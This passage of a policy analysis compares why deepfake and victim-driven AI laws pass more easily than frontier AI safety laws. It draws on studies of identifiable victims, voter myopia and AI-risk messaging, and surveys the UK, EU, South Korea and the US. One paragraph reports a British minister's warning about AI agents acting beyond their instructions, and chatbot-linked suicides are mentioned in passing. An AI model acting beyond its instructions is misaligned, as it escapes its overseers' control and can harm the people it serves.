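Research on lawmakers themselves is more relevant, and it does not show that stories sway them especially easily. In *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers*, Brownson and colleagues (2011) randomly gave 291 legislators, legislative staff and agency officials in six states one of four briefs on breast cancer screening, two built around a woman's story and two around data. Staff said they were most likely to use a brief with a story, while legislators preferred one with data about their state.

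The experiment measured what people said they would use, not how they would vote, and cancer screening arouses less anger than a teenager's death. The split between staff and legislators is still interesting because staff choose much of what a legislator sees. A victim could get a bill onto the agenda by persuading staff, even if the legislator later wants numbers.

Crime laws named after victims, such as Megan's Law on sex offenders, seem to be stronger evidence that identifiable victims help laws pass, but being identifiable is not enough. These laws usually honor sympathetic victims. Kulig and Cullen (2017) found in *Where Is Latisha's Law?* that the people honored by such laws in the United States were disproportionately white, although Black Americans are more often victims of serious violence. Someone also has to notice the case, and the family may need the time and connections to campaign.

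A list of laws named after victims also leaves out the named bills that failed, so it is weak evidence that names help. Sponsors might also name bills that were going to pass anyway. In one case, Minnesota's nudification bill, the same victims supported the bill in the year it failed and the year it passed, so their support cannot explain the different outcome.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Even legislators unmoved by a particular victim have to think about voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether Americans reward presidents for preparing for disasters or only for providing relief afterward. They compared counties' presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness, taking account of the damage from disasters.

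The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, but preparedness spending brought it no detectable gain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. A president who wanted votes would therefore spend too little on preparedness.

A frontier safety law is almost entirely a preparedness measure, so a governor can expect little credit for signing one. A governor who vetoes one will escape blame unless a catastrophe occurs, and may have left office by then. Deepfake laws also prevent future harm, but signing one can look like relief when a victim stands beside the governor.

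Two later studies make voters look more reasonable. Gasper and Reeves (2011), in *Make It Rain?*, found that voters do punish presidents and governors for weather damage, but respond more strongly to what officials do about it, such as when a president refuses a governor's request for aid. This suggests voters pay attention to officials' actions, though the evidence still concerns the period after a disaster. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, used a mathematical model to show that even rational voters may give little credit for prevention, because they often cannot tell whether the spending was needed or whether the official had another motive.

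This argument applies well to AI, because voters who cannot judge how likely a catastrophe is cannot easily tell a prudent audit requirement from a pointless one. It also suggests that credible outside evidence of the danger would help, by making it easier for voters to reward preparation.

However, the disaster research is about spending, and money spent on levees can't go to other things voters want. A frontier safety law costs the state budget very little, which may be why legislators in three states passed such laws by wide margins despite the weak electoral reward. The theory fits governors better, because they would take the blame if an important industry left.

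### Changing how AI risk is described

Several recent experiments deal with AI directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans to see which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

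Jobs came first, children second, and existential risk last. Weapons of mass destruction, a topic much closer to what frontier safety bills address, did moderately well. The researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public on AI, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children.

The ranking fits the success of child-safety bills, but its top theme, jobs, does not fit the legislative record. No tracker shows a group of laws on AI job losses comparable to the deepfake laws. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a partial explanation. People in their focus groups cared about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

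A first-person message about an AI therapist that made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" was among the worst performers, which fits poorly with the idea that personal stories persuade people. Plain statements of risk did better than storytelling for both jobs and children. However, the method measures only relative appeal. A message that finishes last out of six may still persuade someone who hears it alone, and no participant said whether they supported a law.

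Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the famous open letters on extinction and the first international AI safety summit, then rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots. Other AI news that month could have contributed to the rise, but the timing is some evidence that a death can draw public attention to regulation when expert warnings had not.

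*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a different worry, that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. In three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.

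Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, a drop in how serious people thought those harms would be narrowly missed significance after correcting for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

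These results make it less plausible that public attention to deepfakes and chatbots reduces attention to catastrophic risk, although the experiments tested the opposite direction. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the two subjects could still compete for attention and funding inside institutions.

The second experiment also included questions on support for AI policy, but the published article reports only perceptions of risk. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that, in a representative sample of 2,142 Americans, people who read that AI was good for the environment became less supportive of regulating it and more supportive of subsidies. Descriptions of AI can therefore change support for regulation, at least right after people read them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*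 (2026), people chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations whose stated purpose was either safety or innovation, but the study did not vary the kind of harm behind the regulations.

None of these experiments directly tested the argument about AI laws, which would require showing some people a named victim and others a possible catastrophe, then asking each group about a bill to address what it was shown.

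Campaigners have started combining the two subjects. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The firm recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then discussing the Hugging Face hack, and only then catastrophe. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so this is advice more than a finding. If it is right, campaigns about specific harms could help frontier safety bills instead of crowding them out.

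### From a donor's sympathy to a lawmaker's vote

The donation experiments give little support to the claim that these laws passed because of named victims. On average, identifying a victim increased donations by a tiny amount or not at all. An effect as small as a 20-cent increase in a gift does not explain why AI bills fared so differently, or why the House voted almost unanimously for the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

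The experiments also differ from these campaigns in who receives the help. In the experiments, Rokia was supposed to get the money. Adam's Law cannot help Adam Raine, and the children it may protect are statistical lives in Schelling's sense, as anonymous as the possible victims of a catastrophe. A removal duty can help a woman whose images are still online, but most of the people it benefits cannot yet be identified either. The victim in these campaigns is an example of the harm, more like the child on a charity's poster than the recipient of a gift. Small and colleagues mention that charities use such children to raise money for general causes, but their experiments did not test this practice.

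Anger may matter as much as sympathy. In a separate study, Small and Loewenstein found that people were angrier at identified wrongdoers than at unidentified ones, and punished them more. An intimate-image case usually has an identifiable offender, and the chatbot lawsuits name a company. Frontier safety bills also regulate a few well-known companies, but before the summer of 2026 the bills' sponsors could point to little those companies had done wrong.

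Victims and their families may still have been important to the AI laws for reasons unrelated to how much strangers would donate. They did ordinary political organizing: they found sponsors, testified at several hearings and kept returning after a bill had failed. Some also supplied facts that lawmakers needed. Molly Kelley's case, for example, exposed a gap in Minnesota's existing ban that legislators could write a bill to address. Experts who warn about frontier models can describe a danger in detail, but until it has hurt someone, they cannot point to a case in which existing law was tried and failed.

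## The same contrast in other countries

In one sentence of its 2024 election manifesto, quoted by IAPP, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won a large majority that July. Within a year Parliament had made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but by early December 2026 Britain still had no law on the most powerful models.

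The contrast therefore exists in a country without the US Senate's rules, the First Amendment or super PACs. It is not universal, because the European Union and South Korea have both put safety duties on AI developers.

| | Harm-specific law | Frontier measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Crimes of sharing (2023) and creating (2025) fake intimate images | Law promised in July 2024 | Both crimes in force; no frontier bill introduced |
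| European Union | Directive on violence against women (2024); ban on nudification systems (2026) | Chapter of the AI Act (2024) | Directive due in national law by June 2027; ban in force since December 2; frontier duties in force since August 2025 |
| South Korea | Tougher law on deepfake sex crimes (September 2024) | Article of the AI Basic Act (December 2024) | Both in force, with a grace period on fines under the second |
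| United States (federal) | TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Several bills since 2024 | Act in force; no frontier law |

### Britain kept half of the promise

The revenge-porn offence that England and Wales adopted in 2015 had the same gap as Virginia's law. It excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. The Online Safety Act of 2023, which is mostly about platforms, replaced that offence with one that covers any image appearing to show a person in an intimate state.

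Two years later, an act mostly about the use of data made it a crime to create such images or to ask someone else to make them. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, had campaigned for the offence. Ministers brought the offence into force in February 2026, sooner than planned, because of the Grok scandal. They had announced a ban on nudification tools in December 2025, and in January they chose to include it in a bill on crime and policing.

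Ministers weakened the other half of the promise almost at once. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the session, they said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on the most powerful models (Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). The speech included more than 35 bills, but none on this subject (Coulter, *Britain’s new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*). The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention an AI bill. DLA Piper (2026) concluded that the government had decided to put its AI measures into bills on particular sectors.

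Ministers still say the danger is serious. On October 12, 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Britain must prepare for AI agents acting beyond their instructions. He announced plans for responding to such incidents and possible changes to a cybersecurity bill that protects services such as hospitals and water supply, but he did not announce a frontier bill (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He also said developers should "not release the system" if they could not control its risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), though no British law lets the government enforce that advice.

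Britain's AI Security Institute tests many advanced models before release, but only because the developers agree to it. A cross-party committee of MPs found in November that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including no legal right to examine a model and no power to stop its release.

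The cybersecurity bill might fill part of the gap. In mid-October the government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests of their models and penalize companies that refuse. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a developer could fall under the clause if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Smith objects that Parliament had hardly any time to examine such a broad power.

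On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Burnham acknowledged that the cybersecurity bill does not fully deal with the problem, but he wants international principles before a British AI law and hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree on them in November 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he gave no timetable for a domestic bill.

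A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He feared that developers would withhold their models from Britain in response. He called the issue "not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026).

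Smith cites research that gives some evidence of how realistic that fear is. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier law, so something else must have caused the delays there. Even if the AI Act explained the whole four-point difference, it would have affected about one release in 25. But a much smaller market might fare worse, and losing one important model could matter more than these percentages suggest.

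### How frontier duties got into Europe's AI Act

The AI Act began as a product-safety law. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses and required companies to meet safety standards before putting a system on the market for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It barely covered general-purpose models because they have no single use.

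ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the EU's AI Act, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of the models behind such products. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and campaigning against the duties. OpenAI had also lobbied EU officials in 2022, arguing that a general-purpose model was not high-risk in itself.

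The negotiators compromised in December 2023. Developers of most general-purpose models only have to provide documentation and follow copyright rules. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add smaller models. At the time, probably only one or two models, all American, exceeded the Act's threshold, so the heavier duties did not immediately affect Mistral.

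By then the Act had been under negotiation for two and a half years, and its supporters wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. A government that still disliked the frontier duties could defeat them only by voting against the whole Act, including its rules on facial recognition and hiring software. Representatives of all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024, and Parliament passed it in March by 523 votes to 46.

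These duties are heavier than those in any American state. CSIS found that the EU covers more models and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. But the Act itself does not require outside evaluation, which CSIS describes as controversial in Europe too.

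The European case is strong evidence that legislators can be willing to regulate a catastrophe before it happens. It is less clear whether such rules will be enforced. The Commission gained the power to fine frontier developers only in August 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against these companies is politically fragile.

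### What the 2026 amendments delayed and added

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a Digital Omnibus, which it presented as a way to make European companies more competitive. Parliament and the member governments reached a deal on May 7, 2026 (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*). The final text took effect on July 27, according to Cooley.

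The amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into products from August 2027 to August 2028 (SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). They did not change the dates for the duties on models with systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, gained a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

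The same law added a ban on nudification systems. The Commission had not proposed one, because it wrote its draft before the Grok scandal. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, it has been illegal since December 2 to market or use AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material.

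Like Minnesota's nudification law, the ban applies to developers as well as users, but the ban makes an exception for consent. The law firm Paul Weiss advises companies with image, video or audio generators to review their safeguards, such as filtering training data and checking what the model produces. Companies may challenge the ban, but they cannot rely on the First Amendment.

In a single law, European legislators delayed rules about hiring and lending while adding one about fake nudes. Similarly, Colorado delayed its AI discrimination law while other American states passed deepfake bans. European legislators did not delay the duties for frontier AI, perhaps because those bind a few mostly foreign companies, while the high-risk rules affect businesses across the European economy.

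The EU moved more slowly on criminalizing sexual deepfakes. A May 2024 directive requires every member country to criminalize sharing them where this is likely to cause serious harm, but gives countries until June 2027 to do so. The EU's frontier duties took effect almost two years before that deadline. The EU was slower on deepfakes partly because criminal law in Europe is mainly a national matter, and some countries already had their own laws.

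### South Korea passed both within three months

In August 2024 South Koreans learned of Telegram chat rooms, many organized by school or university, where members shared fake nudes of women they knew. One channel had about 220,000 members. Police recorded 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021 and more than 800 by late September 2024. Many victims and suspects were teenagers.

The National Assembly changed the law on September 26, about a month after the scandal broke. In 2020, South Korea had banned making sexual deepfakes, but only if the maker intended to distribute them. Legislators removed that condition and raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven. They also made possessing or viewing such images punishable by up to three years in prison, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not punish viewers.

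The AI Basic Act passed on December 26, with 260 of the 264 members present voting for it. It combined 19 bills, and much of it promotes the Korean AI industry, including through support for data centers and research. One article applies to systems trained with very large amounts of computation. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The government later set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's.

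These duties have cost companies very little so far. Officials expected few systems, if any, to meet the threshold when the Act took effect in January 2026. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. South Korea therefore supports the explanation that frontier rules pass when they cost companies little, while the EU is a partial exception.

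### What differs between the four

| | Control of the legislature | Limits on restricting speech | Leading AI companies | How frontier rules traveled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Republicans, but most Senate bills need 60 votes | Very strict | Most of the world's leaders | Mostly in separate AI bills |
| United Kingdom | Labour, with a large majority | Looser; courts cannot strike down acts of Parliament | Google DeepMind, which has an American owner | Promised as a separate law; now partly in a cybersecurity bill |
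| European Union | No party; Parliament and most governments must agree | Looser; restrictions must be proportionate | Mistral, behind the leaders | Inside a product-safety law |
| South Korea | The opposition to the president | Looser; restrictions must be proportionate | Several, behind the leaders | Inside a law promoting the industry |

Divided government does not explain the results well. South Korea's opposition-controlled Assembly passed the AI Basic Act twelve days after impeaching the president. Britain's Labour government could have passed a frontier AI law at almost any time since July 2024 but has not. The obstacle in Britain has been the government itself, which largely decides what Parliament debates. That fits the veto-holder explanation, but the policy does not seem to depend on one person's judgment, since it changed little when Burnham replaced Keir Starmer. Breese (2026),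 in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

Free-speech law mainly affects harm-specific laws. It helps explain why American judges have blocked election deepfake laws and Minnesota's nudification ban, while the EU could ban nudification systems throughout its territory. It does not explain whether frontier bills pass or fail, since three American states have passed frontier laws despite the First Amendment and Britain, which has no equivalent, has not passed one.

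A domestic AI industry can make frontier laws harder or easier to pass. Domestic companies can lobby their government, as Mistral did in France. But a country without leading developers may fear losing access to their products, the reason Reynolds gave. The EU is a market of about 450 million people that few developers would give up, and its legislators could impose costs on American companies whose employees mostly cannot vote in Europe. California passed a frontier law even though it has more leading developers than any other state.

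The remaining difference is whether the frontier duties were part of a larger law. They passed in the EU and South Korea as a small part of a law that most legislators wanted for other reasons, and they stalled in Britain and in Congress, where their supporters mainly sought separate laws. A larger law can help because opponents have to give up something they want in order to stop the frontier duties, and because the duties get less attention. It can also protect the duties when the law is amended, because companies can seek relief from other provisions. European companies that wanted relief in 2026, for example, could complain about the high-risk rules.

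American experience shows that a frontier AI measure doesn't need to be part of a package to pass, and that being in one doesn't guarantee passage. California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws as separate bills. The Illinois bill that combined frontier safety with children's chatbots did not become law, and the Great American AI Act stalled in Congress partly because its preemption clause drew opposition. A package seems to help only if the rest of it is popular. Britain's harm-specific laws were also passed as parts of larger bills, so packaging cannot explain why the two halves of Labour's promise fared differently.

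All four places passed new laws on fake sexual images, often soon after a scandal. General causes, such as visible victims and existing crimes that lawmakers could extend, therefore probably explain why those laws passed. Outcomes for frontier AI rules varied much more, so local conditions probably matter more for those rules.

A wider survey suggests that lawmakers elsewhere also prefer to regulate misuse. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Prohibitions on what people do with AI were almost four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. Only 22% of the provisions they recorded were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey legally required developers to evaluate their models.

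Comparing four jurisdictions can show very little about causes. They differ in many more than four ways, so several explanations will fit equally well. Their responses are also not independent, because legislators in each could see what the others were doing, and the Grok scandal affected British, European and American legislators at the same time. The package explanation rests on two successes, in South Korea and the EU. South Korea's duties were so light that they might have passed alone, so the EU is the only case in which a package carried demanding duties.
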